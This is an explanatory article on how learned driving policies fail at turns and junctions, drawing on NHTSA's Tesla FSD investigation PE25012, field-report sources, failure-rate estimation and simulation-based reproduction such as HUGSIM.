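# Failures at turns and junctions in learned driving systems, and how they are fixed

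## Learned driving policies and what counts as a manoeuvre failure

A learned driving policy is a trained model that turns sensor input and a route into a driving plan or control commands for a car. Such policies now drive on public roads in human-supervised driver-assistance systems and in robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. A policy can drive well in general and still fail one manoeuvre, such as turning left at a wide junction or waiting at a red light, whenever particular conditions occur together. To fix such a failure, engineers have to find it, reproduce it, diagnose it, limit its harm, retrain the model and check that the fix works on the road. For most of this work, they first need to know what the car did wrong, in which manoeuvre and under which conditions.

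### From cameras to steering

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) summarises conditional imitation learning, a research method in which a model receives a camera image, measurements such as the car's speed, and a high-level command such as "turn left", and outputs one action. The model needs the command because an image of a crossroads does not show which way the car should go.

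Commercial networks take in far more. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy (2026), Tesla's head of AI, listed camera video, maps, navigation, the car's own motion and audio as inputs. He roughly estimated that seven cameras and thirty seconds of history come to about two billion tokens (the units in which a network takes in data), which the network has to reduce to two, the next steering and acceleration. Research models more often put out a plan, such as the car's path over the next four seconds. A separate controller turns that plan into steering and pedal commands, and a poor controller can spoil a good plan. In *LaWanle*, a study of why driving models fail turns, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) swapped the controller on one simulator, and their policy passed half as many turns.

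The older way to build driving software is as a chain of modules. Perception finds the vehicles, pedestrians, lanes and lights, prediction estimates where road users will go, and planning picks a path. The Robot Report describes such a chain in an undated article on the robotaxi company Zoox. The prediction module assigns a probability to each possible trajectory of each moving road user over about the next eight seconds, and repeats the calculation every tenth of a second. The planner uses these weighted predictions to decide how the vehicle will move.

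Every module in a chain can be a neural network, and the part engineers write by hand is often the interface, the fixed list of things that one module passes to the next. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, makes this point about his older competitors. The drawback is what *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls error propagation. If perception classifies a left-turn arrow as a straight-on arrow, the planner will make a good plan for the wrong lane. However, an engineer can inspect each hand-over and see where the mistake came in.

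An end-to-end model is a learned policy trained as one network from sensor input to driving plan, without separate hand-built modules. Training adjusts every part of the network to reduce error in the final plan, so the early layers learn to keep the information needed for the driving decision. Elluswamy grants that modules are easier to debug but argues that they cap performance, since nobody can write down everything people want from a driver. His example is a car that must choose between driving through a large puddle and moving into an oncoming lane that is briefly empty.

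*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes "end-to-end" as an "increasingly overloaded" term. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, treats it as the name of a training strategy, so a network can keep distinct components and still be trained end to end. An end-to-end model can also produce outputs that people can inspect. Tesla's network, for example, outputs detected vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, which its engineers use for debugging. These outputs help narrow the search for the cause of a failure, but they may not identify it, because they can be right even when the action is wrong.

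### Learning by imitation, testing in two ways

Most of these policies learn at least partly by imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, rewards or penalises the policy for the results of its own actions. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for European approval of the company's driver-assistance software, describes a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans".

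The method has a well-known weakness called compounding error. Good drivers are rarely five degrees off course in the middle of a junction, so their recordings hold few examples of how to recover. A policy that errs slightly ends up in a situation it has little training for, errs more, and drifts further.

Whether a test can catch a manoeuvre failure depends on whether the model drives during the test. An open-loop test scores the plans a model makes from recorded situations but does not let the model carry them out. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens this to stepping into a video replay, in which the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the model drives and must deal with the situations its driving creates.

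Some tests are only partly interactive. A table in *DriveE2E*, a 2025 benchmark paper, classifies tests by how the other road users move and where the car's own view comes from. In the paper's own benchmark, the other vehicles replay recorded trajectories and never react, but the simulator generates a new view from wherever the model has steered. This can expose a model that turns too little, but it can't show how an oncoming driver would respond. Simulated drivers that do react, however, can behave unrealistically.

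Measured success at turns depends heavily on the choice of test. Gao and colleagues report that four research models plan successfully on 86–95% of turn samples in NAVSIM, a widely used open-loop benchmark, but pass only 9–68% of turns when driving in closed loop, even though the closed-loop pass rule was more lenient.

### Who is responsible for the driving

The standard SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2 a human must supervise at all times, while at Level 4 the system drives without a human driver within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city. The levels describe the human's and the system's responsibilities, not technical sophistication, a point Tesla stresses about its own Level 2 product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. According to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, Elluswamy has said that version 15 gives customers the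 same software that runs in Tesla's robotaxis. The robotaxis drive in a restricted area with nobody inside, but customers' cars still need an attentive driver at all times.

The same wrong turn can leave very different evidence depending on the level of automation. At Level 2 the driver may take over, leaving only a logged takeover or a complaint as a record of the failure, whereas at Level 4 there is no driver to intervene.

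### The three parts of a manoeuvre failure

A manoeuvre failure is a wrong action that recurs when the car performs a particular manoeuvre under particular conditions. "The car is bad at junctions" is too vague for an engineer to use because it includes neither the action nor the conditions. "The car clipped the kerb on Tuesday at 17:40" isn't an adequate description either, because it covers a single event that won't recur in that form.

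The *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD and includes reports of cars that drove straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane. In this example, the manoeuvre is crossing a junction from a marked lane, the condition is that the lane permits only a left turn, and the wrong action is driving straight on.

That condition is still too loose because it leaves out the route. If the route called for a left turn, the car was in the correct lane and missed its turn. If the route led straight ahead, the car had picked the wrong lane earlier, but at the stop line it could still have legally turned left and let the navigation find a new route. These are two different failures for an engineer to work on, though they look the same to a bystander, so the condition has to include the route. It may also have to include a worn arrow,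 a lane that begins late, or a map that lists the lane as a through lane. Comparing the same junction on other days, and other junctions with the same markings, shows which of these belong in the definition.

A failure is recurrent if it happens at a raised rate, even if the car does not fail every time. Gao and colleagues found research models that pass a turn from one starting position and fail it from a slightly different one. A single report is only a candidate for a recurrent failure until someone has shown a raised rate.

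The failures that matter at junctions fall into seven kinds.

| Kind | What the car does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Path error inside the junction | Heads for the right exit but leaves its proper line | Runs wide in a right turn and hits the kerb |
| Wrong lane or direction | Uses a lane that does not permit its movement, or enters an oncoming lane | Turns left from a through lane |
| Misjudged right of way | Goes when another road user has priority | Turns left across an oncoming car |
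| Signal violation | Passes a red light or stop sign without the required stop | Enters on red at a steady speed |
| Moving off too early | Stops correctly, then starts before it may | Waits at a red light, then pulls away on red |
| Stalling | Stays put although it may go and the way is clear | Stands in the junction after the gap has opened |
| Not taking the turn | Drives past the exit that the route calls for | Continues straight where the route turns right |

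Running a red light and stopping at one but pulling away while it is still red are both illegal, and NHTSA has reports of both. In the second case, the car stopped, perhaps because it recognised that it had to, but failed to stay stopped.

Published studies define failure differently. *LaWanle* counts a turn as failed if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, does not take the turn, stalls, or never reaches the junction. Running a red light or crossing a lane marking still counts as a pass, because Gao and colleagues wanted to know only whether a model can steer through a turn. Their pass rates therefore don't measure whether a model obeys signals. When a car never reaches a junction, the cause is usually an earlier failure on the same drive.

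### Faults, crashes and misuse that fall outside

A sensor fault, such as a dead camera or a blocked lens, gives the policy false input, which may cause even a sound policy to act wrongly. If the wrong action disappears once the hardware is fixed, the policy was not at fault. The distinction is less clear when the sensors work as designed but still miss something. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), "If you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". If low sun hides the same traffic light from a working camera every evening, the resulting error counts as a manoeuvre failure because the condition is identifiable and recurs, even if the best remedy is a different camera.

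Collisions that no driver could have avoided also don't count as manoeuvre failures, and they can dominate the results of a test that includes them. HUGSIM, one of the simulators behind *LaWanle*, deliberately steers another vehicle into the car's path in a quarter of its scenarios. A replay of the recorded human drive scores 0.88 there without the inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them. A replay cannot brake or swerve, so the drop exaggerates how unavoidable these crashes are, but when a competent drive's score falls this far, the score mostly reflects the other traffic. Gao and colleagues therefore exclude any turn that ends in a collision caused by another vehicle.

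Driver misuse means the driver looks away, defeats the attention monitor, or presses the accelerator to override the software's stop. It often occurs together with a manoeuvre failure, which still counts as a failure. The driver's inattention explains why nobody corrected a wrong turn, but not why the software began it. For Level 2 systems, NHTSA is also examining whether the car's unexpected move left even an attentive driver enough time to respond.

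### Why city junctions concentrate the trouble

Geometry partly explains why learned policies fail more often at turns than on straight roads. On a straight road, a car that points two degrees off its lane drifts sideways by about 3.5 centimetres per metre, so a driver or a policy has time to correct it. A ninety-degree turn with a radius of twelve metres is nineteen metres long, so the correct heading changes by almost five degrees per metre. A policy that starts to turn half a metre late is already more than two degrees off. On one simulator, four of the models in *LaWanle* passed 33–56% of the turns and 87–91% of equally long stretches of straight road.

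Traffic is also harder to handle at a junction. On an open road, most nearby vehicles travel in the same direction as the car or stay in a separate lane. At a junction, their paths cross the car's, and the policy has to estimate the speed and intention of an oncoming car, a cyclist on the inside and a pedestrian on the far kerb while its view rotates with the turn.

Several paths are also legal at once. The same camera image may justify going left, right or straight on, from either of two lanes, and only the route determines which path the car should take. Routes are often coarse. Odyssey, another simulator in *LaWanle*, supplies a route that follows the road as a whole and lies metres away from the correct lane at corners.

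Finally, each junction layout is rare. Junctions can combine skewed arms, traffic islands, second turning lanes and oddly placed signals in more ways than any set of recordings covers evenly, while straight roads look much the same everywhere. Elluswamy describes such unusual situations as hard to stage, and Tesla searches its customers' driving for natural examples.

Deployed products show the same pattern, but less strongly. Tesla reports that on fixed routes in six European cities, FSD passed 99.9% of the tests of yielding to cyclists and 99.7% of those at crosswalks, compared with 99.2% at intersections and 98.9% of 6,974 tests at roundabouts. FSD therefore failed between 70 and 80 roundabout tests, though Tesla classes none of these failures as safety-critical.

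### What the companies disclose

How far this applies to a given car depends on how much of its driving is learned, and the public has little information about that beyond the makers' statements.

Tesla makes the strongest claims for learning. Its release notes for version 15, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), announce upgrades to "every part of the end-to-end driving network" and a navigation model that learns from the routes its fleet prefers. So far that model covers only the start and end of a trip, which implies that something else still chooses the route in between. Either could put the car in the wrong lane before a junction. Tesla has not published the size of the network, and it claims a 25-fold improvement in "critical interventions" without defining the term. Its European filing also lists "context-aware system limits" among the safety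 measures, but that overview does not describe what they restrict.

Waymo rejects the pure form. Thirumalai told Axios that such systems "are not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Axios also notes that the industry standards Waymo wants favour a company with its head start. Nearly all of Waymo's own design is learned, however. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Training signals run through all three. The components also pass each other explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts, which engineers can check.

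A separate validation layer in the car then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so it is more than a list of hand-written rules. Neither post reports how often the layer rejects a trajectory.

Zoox and Wayve have disclosed less. Zoox's co-founder Jesse Levinson has described a hybrid that combines neural networks with direct measurement of 3D structure and explicitly coded safety requirements. Zoox has not made public how the planner's decisions are divided between the learned and coded parts. Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Wayve's approach is meant to translate sensor data instantly into driving decisions, whereas traditional designs add coded rules and detailed maps. Wayve's funding announcement, on the website of the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, nevertheless cites a "safety-by-design architecture".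 A Wayve diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details about it.

When a car with a learned driving system drives straight on from a turn-only lane, an outside observer cannot tell whether the network planned it, the navigation route included it, or a safety layer failed to block it.

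## Finding a failure in field reports and defining it

The manufacturer can often settle such a question from the car's log, but first someone has to notice the event and connect it with others like it. The first sign of a failure may come from takeovers, automatic triggers in the fleet's data, crash reports, or owners, police officers and people with cameras. All these sources are selective, and a failure that is common in one may hardly appear in another.

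### Takeovers and fleet data

Takeovers are the most direct evidence from Level 2 cars. When drivers dislike what the car is doing, they brake or steer, and the car logs the takeover. Takeover records therefore include many failures that never become crashes. But drivers also take over because they want a different parking space or are nervous. To help sort these cases, Tesla added a menu to FSD version 14.3.2 in April 2026 that lets the driver choose Critical, Comfort, Preference or Other as the reason for a disengagement.

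Teslarati's *Tesla Summon got insanely good in FSD v14.3.2* (2026) objects that drivers will understand these labels differently and that none of them names the manoeuvre. The reviewer's car had signalled left at a parking-lot exit where left turns are illegal. The reviewer took over and chose "Critical", which some readers thought was the wrong label. The reviewer argues that options such as "Incorrect Maneuver" or "Navigation Error" would have been more useful. An engineer may not need the label to name the manoeuvre, because the log should already show where the car was and what it was about to do. But the driver's reason for taking over is harder to recover, and "Critical" conveys little more than alarm. "Navigation Error" would have directed the engineer to the route, which is probably where this fault lay.

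Drivers sometimes correct the system without taking over. At a stop sign marked "Except Right Turn", the same reviewer felt the car slowing to a stop and pressed the accelerator to carry it through. A count of disengagements would miss that correction, along with every junction where the owner had switched the system off beforehand. Jacobs notes in *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable* that drivers often disengage FSD in more challenging situations. The worst junctions may therefore produce few takeovers, because drivers rarely let the software attempt them.

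An automatic trigger is a rule that makes the car save a stretch of video and sensor data when something specific happens, such as hard braking or a wheel crossing a solid line. It does not depend on the driver's judgement, but people still have to review the recordings. According to Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, hundreds of workers in a Utah office review video from cars running FSD, label good and bad driving, and escalate problems to engineers.

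Triggers can also miss failures when they rely on the same perception as the policy. Suppose a rule saves a clip whenever the car enters a junction on red. If the network has classified the red light as green, the rule does not fire, and the most serious cases go unrecorded. Engineers can catch these cases with evidence that does not depend on the car's reading of the light, such as cross traffic starting to move or the signal state that other cars recorded at the same junction a moment earlier.

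### Crash reports, complaints, police records and videos

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance or automated system was in use at or shortly before the impact. The reports identify the vehicle and the system, but they omit errors that don't lead to a crash, such as a wrong turn into an empty road.

Crash reports can also arrive late. In August NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's reporting, and Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. In a follow-up letter that October, NHTSA (2025) wrote that many of the crashes had occurred "several months or more" before the reports. An engineer or regulator who compares two software versions by their crash reports could easily mistake a backlog of unreported crashes for an improvement in the newer version.

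The public sees even less. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas stood still in live freeway lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons from the federal reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more fatal crashes and raises the same question of what outsiders can learn from such records. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reports a case at a junction, where a Model Y turning left killed a teacher from Batavia. Tesla's data show that its driver assistance was engaged, and Tesla holds the video.

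Owners' complaints include much of what crash reports leave out, because people also complain about frightening incidents that didn't end in a collision. Carrier Management (2025) quotes a Houston driver who told NHTSA in 2024 that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals", so that the car drove through red lights and stopped at green ones. The driver also claimed that Tesla staff had seen the problem on a test drive. A crash report would be unlikely to mention the stops at green lights, but they suggest that the car was misreading the signal and not just ignoring it.

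Owners' beliefs about the cause are less reliable. In December 2026 NHTSA closed a petition about sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million Teslas, concluding that driver error was the most likely explanation. ABC Money's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Acceleration Petition on 2.2m Cars* (2026) points out that the agency declined to proceed for lack of evidence and had not proved the cars blameless in every instance. Complaints about junctions leave the same doubt about the cause until the log shows which system was on and which pedal, if any, the driver was pressing.

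A police report usually gives a time, a place and an account by someone with no stake in the product. But a citation names the driver, and an officer at the roadside can't read the software's state. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, in October 2026, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed this and that the highway patrol had not released the car's model or software version. Without a version number, an engineer can't tell whether the fault still exists in the current software.

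Videos show the lane markings, the signal and the path of the car, often better than any written account. They are also the most selective source, since people post a bad turn but not the many good ones before it. Even so, a few videos can start an official process. In October NHTSA (2026) opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The petition included three links to video footage as evidence. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) notes that the agency has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or deny it.

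### NHTSA's investigation PE25012

The file of NHTSA's investigation PE25012, into traffic violations by cars running FSD, is the largest public collection of junction failures in a deployed product. NHTSA opened the investigation on 7 October 2025, and it covers every Tesla equipped with the software, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It began with 58 reports, of which 44 were owners' complaints and 14 were either media reports or crash reports filed under the Standing General Order. The reports described 14 crashes and 23 injuries, with no deaths.

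NHTSA sorted most of the reports into three groups.

| Alleged failure | Crash reports | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light: enters on red, fails to stay stopped or shows the wrong signal state | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Opposing lane: enters oncoming lanes or tries to turn into a road the wrong way | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Lane use: goes straight from a turn-only lane or turns from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

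The entries happen to add up to 58, but they are not 58 separate events, because some complaints allege more than one failure and the twelve crash-report entries come from eleven listed reports.

The table also shows that a failure's rank depends on the source. Driving into opposing lanes is as common as running red lights in complaints, but it is the rarest of the three failures in crash reports. Perhaps drivers usually intervene before the car meets oncoming traffic, or the oncoming lane is usually empty. A team that ranked its work by crash reports alone would put this failure last, even though it can cause a head-on collision.

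The red-light group contains more than one manoeuvre failure. In all six crash reports, the car approached a red signal and continued into the junction, where it collided with other vehicles. In at least some of the incidents, it had first stopped completely, so the failure was moving off too early.

Several of the events took place at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA had worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the state police before opening the investigation, and it concluded that the problem "may be repeatable". This is the strongest sign in the file of a recurrent failure, because unrelated errors across nearly three million cars would be unlikely to cluster at one set of lights. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to address the issue there, but the opening document gives neither the number of events at the junction nor the remedy. Defining the failure by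 this junction is also only provisional. Something about the place caused the software to fail, perhaps the position of a signal or an error in the map, and other junctions may share it. Once Tesla has changed something at Joppa alone, that junction stops producing evidence that would help to find the others.

When NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla a request for information on 3 December, it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. The total of 80 was 38% higher than the original 58. Press accounts have got this comparison wrong. Electrek (2026) called it a 60% jump, and the Associated Press story by Ott (2026), *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, compared the 62 complaints alone with the 58 reports of all kinds. The letter also lists violations at railway crossings as part of the alleged defect, which were already within the scope of the investigation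 set out in the opening document.

Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to reply, but a week before the deadline it asked for more time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gives Tesla's reasons. Tesla had searched for keywords that people might use to describe a traffic violation. The search returned many unrelated items, and 8,313 records still needed manual review, which would take about 28 working days at roughly 300 records a day. After that, Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions for only ten incidents a week. If just 5% of the remaining records were relevant, the detailed answers would take more than forty weeks.

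Part of the difficulty is the search method. NHTSA had asked for complaints, field reports, internal incident reports, claims and lawsuits, which are largely written records. A keyword search has to allow for different wordings, such as "it ran the light", "it blew through the intersection" or "nearly got T-boned". Searching driving logs for cars that crossed a stop line on red would avoid this problem, but it would give wrong results where the car had misread the signal.

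NHTSA granted Tesla a second extension on 20 February. On 4 March it gave Tesla until 13 April to hand over its tests and software changes, limited by agreement to the versions called FSD (Supervised). The latest memo in the public file, dated 20 March, records another partial extension. No upgrade, recall or closure appears to have followed, and UA.News mentioned the investigation in October 2026 without reporting an outcome.

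PE25012 is a preliminary evaluation, separate from the investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which NHTSA upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, NHTSA uses a preliminary evaluation to look into whether there might be a defect. An engineering analysis means that the agency has found enough to suggest that the problem may be real and significant.

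### Whether the driver had a chance

Much of NHTSA's December letter concerns the driver. The agency asks whether the car gave an alert, how long before the violation the alert came, how fast the car was going, and whether an attentive driver could have prevented the outcome. It counts a missing or late warning as part of the alleged defect, along with the violation.

Level 2 driving is supposed to be safe because a person is there to correct the software's mistakes, which works only if the person has time to correct them. Some of the reports describe a lane change into oncoming traffic that gave the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene.

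According to Ott, Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. The California Highway Patrol took a similar position after the Fairfield crash. NHTSA does not dispute this, and calls the driver "fully responsible at all times" in its opening document. The argument has some force, particularly at red lights, because an attentive driver can see the signal from far away and knows what the car should do.

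A rough calculation shows a weakness in the argument. At 60 km/h, a car needs about 46 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and about 20 if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who expects the software to brake learns that something is wrong only when the car passes the 46-metre point without slowing. The driver then has about 1.6 seconds to notice, decide and move a foot to the brake before even hard braking is too late. Intervening earlier would be safer, but the driver would also override the software at junctions where it was about to stop properly.

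Moving off too early is even harder to supervise, because a driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has little reason to expect it to start again. At an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car is 5 metres past its stopping point after 2.2 seconds.

More warnings would not necessarily help, because a car can warn only about what its software has detected. If the network misclassifies a red light as green, no alert will sound. The display might still reveal the error by showing a green signal to a driver who can see a red one, so NHTSA asks what the screen showed as well as what the system planned. For the engineer, a violation with no usable warning is the same manoeuvre failure as one with plenty of warning, but it deserves higher priority.

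### From scattered events to one definition

The first step in turning field reports into a problem an engineer can work on is to write down the manoeuvre, the conditions and the wrong action. For the lane-use group in PE25012, a first attempt might be: "On a left turn at a junction with signals, in a lane marked left-turn-only, when the route calls for the left turn and the painted arrow is worn, the car drives straight on." Everything after "left-turn-only" is a guess until someone checks it.

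NHTSA's letter is a decent guide to the data needed. For each incident, NHTSA asks for the software version, the version of the map at that spot, the coordinates and the time. For each crash, it also asks for a timeline that starts thirty seconds before the first violation. The timeline should include how the system classified the signals and lane markings, whether that conflicted with the map, which lane the system planned to use, and what the driver did with the pedals and the wheel. With this data, an engineer could tell whether the system misread an arrow or read it correctly but the planner ignored it. The letter does not explicitly list the navigation route, although the definition depends on it.

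The next step is to search the fleet's data for the manoeuvre and the suspected condition, but not the wrong action, so that the search returns every comparable pass through a junction, good or bad. A search for failures alone cannot show whether the condition has anything to do with them.

Suppose that cars were supposed to turn left 4,000 times from lanes with worn arrows and drove straight on 12 times, a failure rate of 0.3%. In lanes with clear arrows, they failed 4 times out of 40,000, or 0.01%. The failure rate is 30 times as high with worn arrows, so the worn arrow belongs in the definition. If the two rates were about equal, the engineer would drop the arrow and try another condition, such as the position of the signal or the version of the map. The difference doesn't prove that worn paint causes the failure, since worn arrows may be more common at old and awkward junctions.

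At Level 2, driver takeovers make the failure count uncertain. If the driver took over before the stop line in another 60 of those 4,000 turns, nobody knows what the car would have done. The failure rate stays at 0.3% if all 60 count as successes and rises to 1.8% if they all count as failures. A report should give both limits, and reviewing the 60 clips should bring them closer together.

Robotaxi operators can find failures more easily because they run the whole fleet and hold every log. Zoox, for example, counted 62 lane crossings that led to one of its recalls. A regulator with only outside reports cannot search the logs this way, which is a good reason to demand the manufacturer's data.

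### Reports without junction passes

The figures in PE25012 are weak evidence of how often the software fails at a junction. They show 80 reports for 2,882,566 vehicles, or roughly one for every 36,000 cars, but this measures how often people report something. A car equipped with FSD may rarely use it, the reports span several years and many software versions, and most failures probably never reach NHTSA.

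Calculating a failure rate requires dividing the number of failures by the number of junction passes. The investigation opened with 25 entries about red lights. If cars running FSD met 10 million red lights over the period, that is one reported failure in 400,000. If they met a billion, it is one in 40 million. A billion is plausible, because if a tenth of the cars used FSD and each met ten red lights a day, they would reach that number in a year. If drivers reported only one failure in a hundred, the true rate would be a hundred times the reported one. Since neither the number of red lights met nor the share of failures reported is known, the 25 entries are compatible with either a rare fault or a fairly common one.

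To measure exposure, NHTSA asked Tesla for miles travelled, vehicle-days and key cycles (the periods between switching a car on and off), month by month and with FSD engaged or not. It didn't ask for the number of red lights or turn lanes the cars encountered. Miles are a weak substitute, because a hundred miles of driving may include no junctions with signals on a motorway or several hundred in a city.

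The mix of roads also changes over time. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's analysis of Tesla's own safety reports, Motorhead (2026) notes that the non-highway share of FSD miles rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in the October 2026 report. With total mileage constant, that would mean about 17% more city driving, so junction failures per mile could rise even if the software had not changed. Motorhead also counts 186% more airbag crashes off the highway than a year earlier, and 160% more on it. The shift towards cities can't account for most of that increase, but the counts do not show how many crashes happened in turns.

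The growth from 58 reports to 80 is just as ambiguous. The system may have gotten worse, but news of the investigation may also have prompted owners to complain about older events, more cars may have been using FSD, and some crash reports came in late.

Even a correct average for the whole fleet could hide the failures that matter most. If cars ran the light on one in every fifty passes through one junction, the few dozen violations there would barely change an average taken over a billion red lights. The useful count covers only passes that meet the written condition, at Joppa and at every junction that resembles it. Tesla's European filing, which reports 6,974 roundabout tests, shows that the company can count opportunities, but it has published no such figure for the junctions in PE25012.

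## Reproducing the failure in simulation and on the road

Once engineers have defined a failure and counted how often it happens, they need to reproduce it. Otherwise they can only guess at its cause, and they can't tell whether a change fixed it or the car succeeded by chance. They can reproduce it in five ways, each of which preserves a different part of the original event.

| Method | What it can reproduce | What it leaves out |
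|---|---|---|
| Replaying the log through the software | What the network perceived and planned at each recorded moment | Everything that would follow if the car took another path |
| Closed-loop driving in a scene reconstructed from the log | Drift, missed turns and stalls at a copy of the real junction | In most set-ups, the reactions of other drivers |
| Closed-loop driving in a synthetic scene | Any layout, signal phase or traffic the engineer sets up | The real look of the place |
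| Test track | The behaviour of the real sensors, steering and brakes | The surroundings and traffic of the junction |
| Return to the same junction | Whatever has stayed the same since the event | Control over traffic, light and signals |

Log replay needs fewer resources than the other methods. The engineer feeds the recorded images and other inputs to the software and checks what it perceives and plans. If a car ran a red light because the network classified the signal as green, the replay should reproduce the error. The first run should use the software version that failed. If its plans differ from those in the car's log, the replay lacks something the car had, such as the right map version or the seconds of video before the clip begins.

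Replay is less useful for testing a new version of the software. If the new version steers a little earlier, the next recorded image still comes from wherever the old version took the car, so the earlier steering has no effect. In *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, the log likewise fixes how far the car gets along its route during replay. Closed-loop tests were possible only in synthetic scenes. In those tests, one planner drove more aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions, a trade-off that replay could not show.

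When a car has missed its turn, an engineer can run a quick check by combining the recorded images with a different route command. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) gave a planner called Hydra-MDP alternative commands at intersections, and the planner ignored more than 30% of them. Scores that reward safe forward motion do not detect this failure, because a car can drive safely along the wrong route.

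Synthetic scenes give the engineer the most control. In a game-engine simulator such as CARLA, the engineer can easily move a signal, repaint an arrow or make an oncoming car brake. The scenes can still use real road layouts, as in *DriveHierarchy* (2026), which couples CARLA with the traffic simulator SUMO on a real road network and includes turns, intersections and roundabouts among its 100 scenarios. CARLA's weak point is its images. *REAP* (2026), a study of automated parking, credits the simulator with robust vehicle dynamics but notes a visible gap between its images and real ones. A policy may therefore fail in CARLA because the street looks unfamiliar, or pass because the road markings are cleaner than real ones. *Cam2Sim* (2026) offers a way to check this by rebuilding a recorded drive in CARLA and giving the driving model either CARLA's images or images reconstructed from the real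 recording. If the failure appears with only one of the two, the images contribute to it.

On a test track, engineers can run the real car and let a failure continue to the point of collision, using a soft dummy as the other vehicle. They can also bring in the real objects involved in the failure, as Waymo did in its tests with school buses in Austin. But painted lanes on open tarmac lack the poles, buildings and worn surfaces of the original junction, and the failure may depend on one of them.

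Going back to the junction restores all of that, but it can take many passes to see the failure again. If the car fails on 2% of its passes, engineers need about 150 passes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 0.3%, they need about 1,000. A safety driver also has to step in before the car does any harm, so nobody sees how the failure would have ended. The junction or the software may also have changed since the failure, as at Joppa, where Tesla had apparently acted before NHTSA opened its investigation.

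### How a reconstructed scene is built and driven

In closed-loop simulation of a reconstructed scene, the policy drives for itself through a copy of a real junction. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how to build one such simulator.

HUGSIM reconstructs a street from the video of one real drive, using a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. It represents the street as millions of soft-edged, semi-transparent blobs, each with its own position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. To produce an image from any viewpoint, it projects the blobs onto the image plane and blends them from front to back. During training, it adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

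HUGSIM treats the ground, the static surroundings and the moving vehicles separately. A ground blob at the wrong height can look right from the recorded positions but make the lane markings bend once the car leaves the recorded line, so HUGSIM forces each small patch of road to be nearly flat. A separate network estimates a box around each moving vehicle, and HUGSIM smooths these noisy estimates with a simple motion model in which a vehicle can only drive forward and turn. Engineers can also add cars from a library of more than 100 real vehicles photographed from every side.

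The policy then drives through the scene in a loop:

1. The simulator renders what the car's cameras would see from its current position.
2. The policy turns these images, the car's speed and the route command into a plan, usually a series of points for the next few seconds.
3. A controller converts the plan into a steering angle and an acceleration.
4. A motion model computes where the car will be a fraction of a second later.
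5. The simulator moves the other vehicles, checks for collisions and returns to the first step.

For the fourth step, HUGSIM uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. For a car at position (x, y) with heading θ, speed v, steering angle δ and acceleration a, the equations are:

dx/dt = v cos θ
dy/dt = v sin θ
dθ/dt = (v / L) tan δ
dv/dt = a

Zhou and colleagues define L as the length of the car, though in the standard model it is the distance between the axles. At a constant steering angle δ, the car follows a circle of radius L / tan δ. With three metres between the axles, 14 degrees of steering gives a radius of 12 metres, and 13 degrees gives 13 metres, so steering one degree too little widens a tight city turn by a metre. The equations leave out tyre slip and the delay between the steering command and the movement of the wheels, both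 of which a real car has.

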